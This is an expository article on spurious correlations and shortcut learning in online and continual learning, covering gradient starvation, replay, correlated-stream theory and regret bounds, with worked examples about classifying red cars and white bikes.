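# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in online and continual learning

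## What a shortcut is, and how learning from a stream works

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between some property of the data and the correct answer that holds in the data a system learned from but fails elsewhere. A system that relies on such a link has learned a shortcut. Much research on shortcuts concerns models trained once on a fixed, shuffled dataset. Online and continual learning systems keep updating as data arrive, in whatever order they come. The order matters because long stretches of a stream may contain no examples where the spurious correlation fails.

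### Red cars and white bikes

Suppose a system has to tell cars from bikes, and every car it has seen so far was red and every bike white. In this example from *Continual Feature Selection* (Lesort, 2022), a model could easily learn to rely on colour, because colour solves the task perfectly on the data seen so far. Shape does too, but shape is a *core feature*, a property whose relation to the target (the answer the system has to give) holds everywhere people will use the system. Colour is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the target in the data seen but not everywhere. If the system bases its predictions on colour, colour is its *shortcut*.

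Now the system moves to a town with white cars and red bikes. Any difference between the training data and later data is a *distribution shift*. This one is a *correlation reversal*, because a cue that indicated one answer now indicates the opposite. A system that relies only on colour falls from 100% correct to 0%. If the town's vehicles came in mixed colours, it would still get about half of them right, so a reversal exposes a shortcut more clearly than scrambling the cue does. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) presents a training method (IRM) that favours features whose relation to the target is the same in several environments. The paper used a correlation reversal on handwritten digits coloured red or green. A model trained the ordinary way had high accuracy on the training data but did worse than chance once the colours were reversed.

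The usual way of checking a model does not catch this. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars always stood at the top right or bottom left of the image, the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout and dropped to guessing when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot tell these rules apart, however large it is. (Geirhos and colleagues apply the word "shortcut" to the whole decision rule. It works equally well for the feature on which the rule rests.)

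### Spurious for whom, and where

Statisticians call a correlation spurious when it is not causal. Machine-learning researchers mostly use the word differently. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) reviewed 287 papers and found that only 4% framed spuriousness causally. The most common framing, in 44%, was that a model should use correlations that generalize to unseen data. A correlation can generalize without being causal. For example, the range of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so a model could predict one from the other reasonably well, even though neither causes the other.

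Whether a correlation is spurious depends on where the system will be used, though. Bell and Wang point out that if a correlation had to hold under every possible distribution, all correlations would be spurious, because some possible distribution breaks each of them. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) defines a spurious correlation as a co-occurrence that happens in development but not in deployment. If the vehicle classifier is only used at a rental depot where all cars are red and all bikes are white, colour is a good feature for it. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, also notes that spurious features are not always harmful, and tests for harmful reliance by reversing the correlation.

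A system that keeps learning will be used partly on future data. Lesort concludes that, at any given moment, nobody can know whether a feature is good without access to that data. The best the learner can do is use what it has and revise later.

### Three things that can change

The inputs may change, as when green cars or night scenes appear and the learner has no experience of them. The relation between a cue and the target may change, as when red starts to appear with bikes. If the learner acts, the situations it visits may also change because its own behaviour has changed, even though the world has not.

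Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, give a measure for each of the first two. *Diversity shift* comes from non-causal features that occur in only one of the two environments, and *correlation shift* from non-causal features that occur in both but go with different labels. For a cue z with a handful of values, where p describes the training data, q the test data and y the label, correlation shift is

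D = ½ Σ_z √(p(z) q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)|

If both places have equal numbers of red and white vehicles, fully reversing the colours gives D = 1, the highest possible value. Mixing the colours at random gives D = 0.5.

A red bike is still a bike, so when the colours switch, the correct label for the complete image stays the same. Only the relationship between colour alone and the label changes. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) includes a dataset built to show this. It selects combinations of digit and colour so that 90% and 80% of the higher digits are green in two training environments and 10% are green in the test environment, while the rule linking complete images to labels stays fixed. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, would call this a *virtual drift*, in which new inputs appear but the correct answers to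 old ones don't change. In a *real drift*, the same input calls for a different answer than before. A learner that uses shape can handle the virtual drift without any update. A learner that uses colour makes errors just as if the rules had changed, and it may respond by *tracking*, continually adjusting to the present part of the world and replacing one colour code with the next without ever learning shape.

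### One update at a time

A neural network computes its answers from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights, written θ. In online learning the network updates these sample by sample, or in small batches, as data arrive. At step t it makes predictions for the new batch B_t. A loss function L turns the errors into a single number. The gradient, ∇L, gives the direction in which a change of the weights would raise that number fastest, and the update takes a small step the other way:

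θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η ∇L(θ_{t−1}; B_t)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Nothing in the formula refers to any data except the current batch.

Shuffling makes that tolerable because a batch picked at random roughly represents the whole dataset. Its gradient therefore approximates the gradient for all the data, and the peculiarities of one batch tend to cancel those of the next. In a *correlated stream*, where neighbouring samples resemble each other, they do not cancel. In *Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients*, Han, Gokay and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between successive gradients, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The values centred on 0 with shuffled video and could come close to 1 with video in its natural order. One network, already trained on ordinary photographs, classified 74.4% of a standard set of images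 correctly by comparing them with their nearest neighbours. After training on one in-order pass through a video of a walking tour of Venice, its accuracy was 1.8%. When Han and colleagues removed from each gradient the part that pointed the same way as the recent ones, accuracy was 51.8%. The same near-repetition of gradients arises when the stream is an agent's own path through an environment, according to *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning.

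In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) locate the problem more exactly, at least for networks that learn by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. They shuffled a photograph collection once and then fed it through in a fixed order, with each batch repeating most of the one before. A small network reached 77.4% accuracy this way, the same as with ordinary shuffling. But these batches lacked near-duplicates. The average similarity between images in a batch was 0.004, against 0.665 in batches from a 12-hour walking video, and Martinović and colleagues conclude that similarity within the batch is the main difficulty. *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream* (2023) reports that learning from a correlated stream can match shuffled learning, when both take one sample at a time, by combining pre-training, a suitable pace of weight updates and no momentum (carrying earlier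 gradients forward into the next step).

None of these video experiments measured reliance on a spurious cue, but they show that a long stream may contain little information. For example, a camera that follows one red car for a minute at 15 frames a second records 900 images but provides only one observation of the link between colour and vehicle.

### Continual learning and forgetting

*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) defines continual learning as learning incrementally from a stream whose distribution changes over time, so that knowledge accumulates and new learning does not overwrite old. Neural networks are bad at this. A network trained on task A and then on task B rapidly loses its ability to do A, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. This happens because the updates for B move the weights away from values that worked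 for A. The network has enough capacity for both tasks, since it can learn them together when their examples alternate.

Reducing a model's forgetting can also make it worse at learning new tasks. *Stability* is the ability to keep old knowledge, *plasticity* is the ability to acquire new knowledge, and increasing one often reduces the other. An average score doesn't show which of the two a model lacks, because a model that scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second has the same average as one that scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

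The difficulty of the problem depends on what the learner has to work out for itself. *Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) distinguishes three settings and illustrates them with handwritten digits that arrive two at a time. In *task-incremental* learning, the network always knows which pair a digit comes from and only has to choose between the two. In *domain-incremental* learning, the question stays the same while the inputs change. For example, the network has to say whether a digit is even or odd, but isn't told which pair it came from. In *class-incremental* learning, the network has to identify the digit from all ten, which includes telling apart digits it never saw together. The cars and bikes are a domain-incremental problem because the two possible answers stay fixed while the circumstances change.

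*Replay* is the most widely used defence. The learner stores some past samples and mixes them into later updates, usually by adding their loss to the loss on the current data. This in effect restores a little of the shuffling that is lost when data arrives as a stream.

*Elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) stores no samples. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, compare it to a spring that ties each weight to its value at the end of task A, with stiffer springs for the weights that mattered more. While the network learns task B, it minimizes

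L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_{A,i})²

Here L_B is the loss on B, θ*_{A,i} is the old value of weight i, and λ sets how much the old task counts. F_i, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how much performance on A would drop if that weight changed. The penalty has to vary between weights. In the tests of Kirkpatrick and colleagues, penalizing all weights equally preserved much of A but left the network unable to learn B properly.

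The two methods gave very different results on the digit pairs. The figures are final accuracies in per cent, and replay kept 100 examples of each digit.

| Setting | In sequence, no remedy | EWC | Replay | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 84.3 | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Domain-incremental | 60.1 | 63.0 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Class-incremental | 19.9 | 20.6 | 88.8 | 98.2 |

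These methods aim to preserve whatever the network learned, including shortcuts. Lesort argues that if a network solved its first task by colour, EWC will assign high importance to the weights that encode colour and penalise changes to them. Replay can reduce this problem because it trains on old and new data together, so a feature that separates the classes only within one task (a *local spurious feature*) no longer works. But if all the cars in memory are red, replay can't correct a reliance on colour until a car of another colour appears.

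### Learners that choose their own data

In *reinforcement learning*, unlike the settings described so far, the learner affects which data it receives. The learner is called an *agent*, and it acts in an environment. At each step the environment is in some *state*, the agent takes an action, and a new state and a numerical reward follow. The agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by changing its policy to collect more reward over time. The states it visits therefore depend on its policy. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* that an ordinary policy update can change which states appear in the data even though the environment has not changed.

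An agent's choice of actions can reinforce or weaken a shortcut. An agent that earns rewards for finding bikes, and has learned to head for white things, will see few red bikes, so it will get little evidence against its rule. *Exploration* means choosing actions to reach unfamiliar states and learn from them. It might bring the agent to a street with a red bike, or to many new streets where all the bikes are white.

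### What different kinds of evidence can test

Wibowo and colleagues warn that good performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under another. Likewise, results from one kind of study may not carry over to another. Theory can explain why a learner favors one cue over another and what a stream leaves undetermined, but under assumptions that real networks meet only partly. A controlled test with a reversing cue can show that the cue caused a failure, because the experimenters introduced it. Experiments on task sequences and single-pass image streams can track whether a shortcut fades, persists or spreads to other tasks, though mostly with data that the learner had no part in choosing. Testing whether an agent's own actions lead it to cases that contradict its shortcut requires experiments on exploration. Studies of robots and language-model agents come closest to practical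 use. They can show that these systems rely on misleading cues, but the source of that reliance is harder to establish because so much else varies at once.

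## Theory: why gradient training learns the easy cue first

Colour and shape both separate the red cars from the white bikes, so the data alone cannot explain why a network relies on colour. One reason is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complicated ones. The other is *gradient starvation*. Once a network has learned one useful feature, its errors shrink, and so does the gradient it needs to learn other features.

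### Gradient starvation

The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which analysed a frequent and a rare feature of the same class and showed that the frequent one slows down the learning of the rare one. The mechanism already appears in logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. Suppose the model gives each vehicle a score

f = w_s x_s + w_c x_c

where x_s describes its colour and x_c its shape. A positive score means "car" and a negative one "bike". If the label y is +1 for cars and −1 for bikes, the margin m = y f is positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The usual loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), and a gradient step on one example changes the shape weight by

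Δw_c = η y x_c / (1 + e^m)

The factor 1/(1 + e^m) depends only on the margin m. In an untrained model the margin is 0 and the factor is 0.5. Once colour alone gives a margin of 4, the factor is about 0.018, so the shape weight grows about 28 times more slowly, even though the example contains as much information about shape as before.

For this to hurt shape and not colour, the model has to learn colour faster. Suppose the colour values are ±5 and the shape values are ±1. Each step then changes the colour weight five times as much as the shape weight, and each unit of colour weight adds five times as much to the score, so colour contributes 25 times as much to the margin. When the margin reaches 4, shape accounts for only 0.15 of it. With more training on the same kind of data, the margin grows more and more slowly and the ratio stays the same. If the colours then reverse, the model misclassifies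 every vehicle.

Colour gives a white car a margin of about −4, so its factor is 0.98, about 55 times that of a red car. How fast the core feature recovers therefore depends heavily on how often such counterexamples appear.

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for neural networks. They write s_i for the strength of feature i in the training data, as the network represents it, and z_j* for the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

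dz_j* / d(s_i²) < 0

Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger weakens the trained network's response to j. Their theorem shows that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when training couples them. The proof covers two classes, two features and a specific form of coupling. It also assumes a network so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights. Such a network mostly reweights features it had from the start, whereas real networks also build new ones.

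A small experiment shows the effect without that last assumption. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two crescents of points. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After they moved the points slightly so that a straight line just fitted between the crescents, the network used only the horizontal coordinate, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the optimizer and adding standard regularization did not restore the curved boundary.

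### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs:

L = Σ_i log(1 + e^(−m_i)) + (κ/2) Σ_i f(x_i)²

Here κ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages high confidence, so the network gains less from continuing to strengthen a single feature. In the linearized analysis, the penalty removes the coupling between features.

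They tested spectral decoupling on the red and green digits from the IRM paper, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, which limits a perfect shape rule to 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images and spectral decoupling 68.4%. IRM reached 67.1%, but it requires knowing which environment each training image came from. All the methods were tuned on the test environment, so these figures show what is possible when the reversal is known in advance. The test also doesn't isolate starvation, because the wrong labels made colour a better predictor of the training labels than shape, and ordinary training would have favoured colour anyway.

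Spectral decoupling did not stop the network from learning colour. On blank coloured images, the networks trained with and without it both scored 9.4%, which means that both followed the reversed colour. But the ordinary network was almost completely certain of its answers, while the network trained with spectral decoupling was less certain, so when an image contained a digit, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour.

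One test was to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs, with blond men making up 0.85% of the training images. The method raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Researchers have since tried it on task sequences.

Starvation can also be useful. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that ignoring weaker features may protect a network from overfitting if the dominant feature remains predictive.

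### How simple the cue is, and how often it is right

Researchers have measured a feature's simplicity in several ways, such as by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) measure it by how long gradient training takes to learn the feature. Their inputs are strings of +1s and −1s. In the main version, the core feature is the *parity* of some of the positions, meaning the product of their values, and the cue is the parity of a smaller set of other positions. In one typical experiment, the core used ten positions and the cue used four. Parity quickly gets harder to learn as positions are added, because knowing all but one of the values gives no hint of the answer. A second version uses *staircase* functions, in which small groups of positions give partial hints and the network learns the function step by step.

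The experimenters also choose how often the cue agrees with the label. Below, ε is the share of counterexamples, so a cue that is right 90% of the time has ε = 0.1.

The main experiments used a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons, trained on fresh samples at every step. Simpler cues delayed learning of the core feature more, but even a cue almost as complex as the core feature caused a delay. Training time changed little with the cue's reliability until the cue was right about 80% of the time, then rose steeply. Even when the cue was right 99% of the time, the network eventually learned the core feature perfectly.

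The logistic factor from before explains much of the delay. A model that uses only the cue has the lowest loss when its margin on agreeing examples is log((1 − ε)/ε). The factor is then ε for agreeing examples and 1 − ε for counterexamples, so its average is 2ε(1 − ε). An untrained model has 0.5. Relative to training without a spurious correlation, the gradient for the core feature is therefore multiplied by

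4ε(1 − ε)

which is 0.36 for 10% counterexamples and 0.04 for 1%. Qiu and colleagues prove this for a network in which one part has learned the cue as well as possible and the rest has learned almost nothing. A simpler cue reaches that point sooner, so the slowdown also starts sooner.

Different neurons learned the two features. Some put their largest weights on the cue's positions and kept them there, while the neurons that later learned the core feature were mostly ones that had not learned the cue early on. The cue neurons' weights stayed large even after the network had learned the core feature if the cue was highly reliable, but shrank if it was right only about 60% of the time.

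This separation makes the shortcut fairly easy to correct if balanced data is available. Qiu and colleagues retrained only the last layer on data in which the cue was right half the time. In the parity task, this raised the average last-layer weight of the core neurons from 1.6 to 57 times that of the cue neurons. But the cue stays in the network, and later updates to the last layer could presumably make the network rely on it again.

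The results are worse when data is limited. With a fixed set of 20,000 parity samples, many runs ended with little reliance on the core feature, and the outcome depended heavily on the random initial weights. With fresh samples, the cue only delays learning of the core feature, because new counterexamples keep coming, but a network can memorize the few counterexamples in a fixed set.

A network also doesn't always learn the cue before the core feature. Some correction methods stop training early and treat the examples the network gets wrong as counterexamples. This worked for parity, but in the harder staircase task the network learned both features at the same time, and the methods identified the counterexamples poorly.

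### A proof for the XOR problem

Qiu and colleagues start their analysis from assumptions about what the network has already learned. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) instead follows a two-layer network from its random initial weights to the end of training.

Each input has d values, each +1 or −1. The label is y = −x_1 x_2, so it is +1 when the first two values differ and −1 when they match (exclusive or, XOR). The third value, x_3, is the cue, which equals the label except in a fraction ε of the examples. The remaining values are noise. Training updates both layers of the network using the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step.

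The theorem has several conditions:

- The share of counterexamples is far below 1/log d, so it goes to zero as d grows.
- Each batch has far more than d log⁶ d samples, and more still if the initial weights are very small.
- The initial weights and the learning rate are small, and the network is wide enough.

Under these conditions, as d grows, accuracy after about log(d)/η steps approaches 100% on examples where the cue is right and 0% on counterexamples. Margalit Glasgow had already proved that about the same amount of training is enough to learn XOR when there is no cue.

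The network learns the cue faster because x_3 predicts the label on its own, while x_1 and x_2 are each useless without the other. At first the cue weights and the core weights both grow by a roughly constant percentage per step, but the cue gets an additional push that is larger by a factor of about √d. Once the cue dominates, the network classifies most examples correctly with high confidence, and the growth of the core weights becomes exponentially small in the margin. Gradient starvation therefore also occurs in a network that learns its own features.

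The theorem describes a run of a certain length. It does not say that the network would never learn XOR. If ε stays constant as d grows, the cue weights stop growing around the margin log((1 − ε)/ε), and the core feature has a chance to catch up. In simulations with enough counterexamples, several neurons picked up XOR around step 500, while others kept the cue. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that the core feature overtakes the cue only for an idealized model of a single neuron, in which this takes a training time (steps multiplied by learning rate) of about

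τ = log(√γ / w_0) / (2ε(1 − ε)γ), with γ = log((1 − ε)/ε)

where w_0 is the initial size of the core weights. With w_0 = 0.01, going from 10% counterexamples to 1% makes the wait about 5 times longer, and going to 0.1% makes it about 32 times longer. So the core feature probably does win eventually if counterexamples keep arriving at a steady rate, which agrees with the parity experiments, but the wait may be longer than the training.

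### Larger learning rates

The learning rate can change how much a network relies on a cue. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained many networks at different learning rates and tested them on data where the cue carried no information about the label. Accuracy generally rose with the learning rate until training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest average test accuracy across learning rates, in per cent. ResNets are standard image networks, and the plain networks are simpler networks without image-specific layers.

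| Core feature and cue | Network | Counterexamples in training | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit shape, colour | ResNet18 | 2.5 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Digit shape, colour | Plain | 2.5 | 72.7 | 76.1 |
| One digit, a brighter digit beside it | ResNet50 | 2.5 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| Long parity, short parity | Plain | 10 | 55.3 | 85.7 |
| Photographed object, digit | Plain | 25 | 35.2 | 35.4 |

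The effect can be very large, but it was almost absent in the last case. On the celebrity photographs, a larger pre-trained network improved from 40.9% to 48.2% on its worst group.

Barsbey and colleagues explain this by the growth of the network's outputs. Large steps make the outputs grow quickly, so a network that relies on the cue becomes confidently wrong on counterexamples. With a margin of 4 on examples that agree with the cue and −4 on counterexamples, the loss on one counterexample is about 220 times the loss on one agreeing example. If all outputs double, the ratio rises to about 24,000. The counterexamples then dominate the updates, which are large enough to disrupt the parts of the network that rely on the cue. In the experiments, test accuracy correlated strongly with the largest share of the loss that counterexamples reached during training. This fits the explanation but doesn't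 prove it, and Barsbey and colleagues say a full account is still missing.

It is doubtful that the result carries over to online learners. The networks in these experiments trained on shuffled data, usually until they got every training example right. With 2.5% counterexamples and batches of 100, about 92% of batches contain at least one counterexample. A stream may go a long time without any, and meanwhile larger steps only make the model rely on the cue sooner. Timing could also matter, because in a test on ordinary photographs, almost all the benefit came from large steps in the first 1,000 updates. Counterexamples in a stream arrive at unpredictable times, so an online learner might have to keep its steps large throughout, at the risk of overwriting what it learned earlier.

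An online learner's step size also determines how fast it adapts. Suppose a model with a single weight on colour, values of ±1 and a squared-error loss has fully learned one colour code. If the colours reverse, its predictions switch to the new code after 7 examples with a learning rate of 0.1, and after 693 with a learning rate of 0.001. The faster model makes far fewer errors on the stream, but it still doesn't use shape. A higher score from larger steps could therefore mean that the learner relies less on the cue or that it tracks the cue better. A test with randomly mixed colours, like the one Barsbey and colleagues used, would distinguish these explanations.

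### Independent samples from a fixed distribution

Qiu and colleagues call their setting online, as do LaBonte and Muthukumar, because the network sees each sample only once. But they draw every sample independently from a fixed distribution. The XOR proof also requires large batches and does not cover single-sample updates. None of this theory covers consecutive samples that resemble each other, or a cue whose reliability changes during training.

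The order of the data can matter even when the share of counterexamples stays the same. With 10% counterexamples in shuffled data, a model that uses only colour settles at a margin of about 2.2, and shape still gets 36% of its normal gradient. If all the counterexamples come at the end of the stream, the margin keeps rising past 2.2 before the first one appears, and the gradient for shape keeps falling. When the white cars and red bikes arrive, they produce large gradients for both colour and shape. In the example with colour values of ±5, changes in the colour weight contribute 25 times as much to the correction as changes in the shape weight, so the model mostly learns the reversed colour code.

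## Theory: what correlated data hide, and what online guarantees do not cover

The proofs about simple cues assume independent samples. Other theoretical work, mostly on simpler models, derives how much a learner can find out from samples that depend on each other. It usually treats the stream as a *Markov chain*, a random process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

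### Mixing time

A chain's *mixing time* is roughly how long it takes until its starting point no longer matters. Let P^t(x, ·) be the distribution of the state t steps after the chain was in state x. The *stationary distribution* π gives the share of time the chain spends in each state in the long run. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The mixing time is

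τ_mix = the smallest t for which max_x TV(P^t(x, ·), π) ≤ 1/4

The threshold of 1/4 is a convention. After ten mixing times the distance is at most 0.001.

Suppose a camera drives through two kinds of district, and each image has a 1 in 10,000 chance of crossing into the other kind. After t images the distance from the long-run distribution is ½(1 − 0.0002)^t, so the mixing time is about 3,500 images. A million images cover only about 100 stretches, each in one kind of district. An estimate of the share of time the camera spends in each kind has a standard error of 5 percentage points, the same as with 100 independent samples. A million independent samples would reduce it to 0.05 points.

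The same images can contain much more information about things that change quickly than about things that change slowly. If new vehicles keep passing, the learner gets a great many observations of how shape relates to the target. But if the colour code depends on the district, the learner gets only about 100 observations of the code.

A rare condition may be missing altogether from correlated data. If the colours are reversed in 1% of the camera's images, and each visit to a reversed district lasts 10,000 images on average, there is about a 36% chance that a million images include no reversed district. With independent samples, the chance would be practically zero.

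### Least squares on a correlated stream

Bresler, Nagaraj and colleagues (2020), in *Least Squares Regression with Markovian Data*, worked out what this dependence costs in linear regression, where the learner looks for the weights that predict a number with the smallest squared error. They measure the error on a fresh sample from the stationary distribution and split it into two parts. The *bias* is what remains of the distance from the initial weights, and the *variance* comes from noise in the data. With T independent samples, d features and noise of variance σ², the bias shrinks roughly as e^(−T/κ) and the variance as σ²d/T. The condition number κ is large when some direction in the data is rare or weak. On a Markov chain, the best that any algorithm can guarantee in general is roughly

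bias: e^(−T/(κ τ_mix)), variance: τ_mix σ²d/T

In effect, the learner has T/τ_mix samples.

The chain in the variance proof resembles the problem of judging how reliable a cue is. One feature is active at a time, and it keeps the value +1 or −1 for about τ_mix steps, while the label is always 1. The best weight for a feature is the fraction of its active time in which it matches the label minus the fraction in which it doesn't. The learner has to estimate these fractions, and a long stay at one value provides little more evidence than a short one.

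The crude method of keeping one sample per mixing time and discarding the rest reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. In the worst case this loses almost nothing, because the discarded samples are copies of the ones kept. The proof spaces the samples further apart, by a factor that grows with log T, to make the remaining dependence negligible. In one setting that Bresler and colleagues discuss, this factor is 100 for a million samples. That would leave the camera with two images, so the guarantee is only useful for much longer streams.

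Correlation in the data need not increase the variance if the linear model is correct and the noise is independent of the state. In that case, Bresler and colleagues run many copies of the learner in parallel, give each copy samples that are far apart, and average the results. This uses all the data and brings the variance back to σ²d/T, though the bias still shrinks slowly. These conditions could hold for a rule based on shape if its errors are scattered at random, but they don't hold for a rule based on colour, because its errors come in long runs, one for each reversed district.

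Ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size does worse than these methods. When the noise depends on the state, the expected weights on some chains stay wrong by an amount proportional to the step size, however long training lasts. This happens because the current weights reflect the latest samples, which are related to the next one on a correlated stream. Averaging the weights over time doesn't remove this error. When the noise is independent, the weights converge, but the variance can be larger than necessary by a factor of τ_mix.

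### Replay as a way to break up correlations

Replay can do more than protect old knowledge. Bresler and colleagues studied it on an autoregressive chain, in which each sample is a slightly changed copy of the previous one:

x_{t+1} = √(1 − ε²) x_t + ε g_{t+1}

Here g is fresh random noise, and the mixing time is about (log d)/ε². Gradient descent on the samples in order does no better in this setting than dropping data. The replay version collects a long buffer, skips the first few samples so that successive buffers are nearly independent, and trains on samples drawn at random from the buffer. This replaces the factor τ_mix with √τ_mix in both bias and variance. With a mixing time of 10,000, the factor falls from 10,000 to 100.

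Replay works here because neighbouring samples are similar but not identical. A long buffer covers many directions, and sampling from it at random lets successive updates correct different errors. For ε = 0.2, the theorem requires a buffer of at least 78,125 samples and on the order of 10^19 features, but replay also had a clear advantage in a simulation with ten features and a buffer of 10,000.

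Training on samples in reverse order can work better than picking them at random. Jain, Nagaraj and colleagues (2021), in *Streaming Linear System Identification with Reverse Experience Replay*, studied a learner that predicts the next state of a linear system from the present one. The noise in one step becomes part of the next input, which biases the updates. If the learner goes through each buffer backwards, each state it reaches is independent of the noise in the samples it has already used from that buffer, and the bias disappears. The resulting error is close to the theoretical minimum. In their simulations, both in-order training and random replay remained biased.

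In practice, the mixing time is usually unknown. *Multiscale replay* (Nakul, Li and Pananjady, 2026) removes the need to know it by going through the buffer several times, first with samples half a buffer apart, then a quarter, and so on. With a buffer of about a million samples and an effective mixing time of 3,500, the passes with up to 256 samples behave almost as if the data were independent. This reduces the number of updates, but the learner still has to collect the whole buffer.

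The worst case is too pessimistic for some problems. *Sharp Rates in Dependent Learning Theory* (Ziemann, Tu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the sample size need not be divided by the mixing time when a model is fitted to all the data at once. This holds for squared error and many kinds of model, if the chain mixes fast enough and there is enough data. The strength of the correlation between the model's errors along the stream still matters, so the colour rule's long runs of errors would still increase the amount of data needed.

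All these guarantees depend on the stream eventually reaching every relevant state. *High-Probability PL-SGD with Markovian Noise* (2026) describes uniform mixing as a standard assumption in this kind of analysis. Under uniform mixing, the chain approaches its long-run distribution at a guaranteed rate from any starting state.

### Regret

Online learning theory makes no such assumption. The data may come from any source, even an adversary. At each step the learner makes a prediction, receives feedback and updates its model. Its *regret* after T steps is

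R_T = Σ_t ℓ_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ_t ℓ_t(θ)

where θ_t is the model at step t and ℓ_t is the loss on that step's data. The second sum is the total loss of the best single model, chosen in hindsight. If R_T/T goes to zero, the learner does as well on average as that model. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook *Online Learning* (2019), Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi points out that this measures a learning algorithm on an individual sequence of data. It does not measure the model that exists at the end of training.

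Both sums cover only the situations in the stream. Suppose the stream consists of a million red cars and white bikes, and a learner makes ten mistakes before it starts telling them apart by colour. If each mistake counts as a loss of one, its regret is at most ten. In a town where the cars are white and the bikes are red, the same rule would get every vehicle wrong.

Low regret doesn't show whether a learner has found the core feature or is tracking the cue, even if the stream includes reversals. A model that needs 7 examples to switch colour codes makes about 700 errors in a million images with 100 reversals, so it is right 99.93% of the time. A model that uses shape would score only slightly higher.

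A bound on regret can be converted into a guarantee about new data. If the samples are independent, a model picked at random from θ_1, …, θ_T has, on average, an expected loss at most R_T/T above that of the best fixed model. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents this *online-to-batch conversion*, and *Generalization Bounds for Dependent Data using Online-to-Batch Conversion* (2024) extends the approach to dependent data. But the guarantee for independent samples only covers new data from the same distribution as the stream.

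Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization*, apply regret to whole environments. In each round an adversary chooses a mixture of given environments, and the learner suffers the loss on that mixture. With the red and green digits from the IRM paper, the colour cue would be right between 80% and 90% of the time in every mixture of the two training environments. To reach the test environment's 10%, the adversary would have to give one training environment a weight of 8 and the other a weight of −7. Rosenfeld and colleagues also consider slightly negative weights as a model of extrapolation, and prove that doing well on all such combinations is computationally much harder.

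### Two worlds with the same stream

Suppose a system directs vehicles to one of two car parks. So far it has seen only red cars, which belong in the north car park, and white bikes, which belong in the south one. The correct car park depends on vehicle type in world 1 and on colour in world 2. Then a white car arrives. It belongs in the north car park in world 1 and in the south one in world 2.

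Up to that point both worlds produce the same stream, so any algorithm has the same probability q of sending the white car north in both. Its probability of error is 1 − q in world 1 and q in world 2. These add up to 1, so in at least one of the worlds the algorithm is wrong with probability at least 1/2. An algorithm that makes no random choices is certain to be wrong in one of them.

More data of the same kind, a larger network, or longer training doesn't help, because the data would be the same in both worlds. Even if these two worlds were the only possibilities, the system couldn't determine which one it was in. Its regret up to that point is also the same in both, so no regret bound can distinguish them.

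The argument still applies if the stream could have included a white car but happened not to. If this happens with probability p, the probability of error in the worse of the two worlds is at least p/2. The camera has a 36% chance of missing the reversed districts, so its probability of error in the worse world is at least 18%. Bresler and colleagues use the same argument to prove their bound on the bias. Their chain has two states, and the true weight for the rarer state is either +1 or −1. The learner can't determine the sign until the chain visits that state, and a long mixing time makes it more likely that the chain hasn't.

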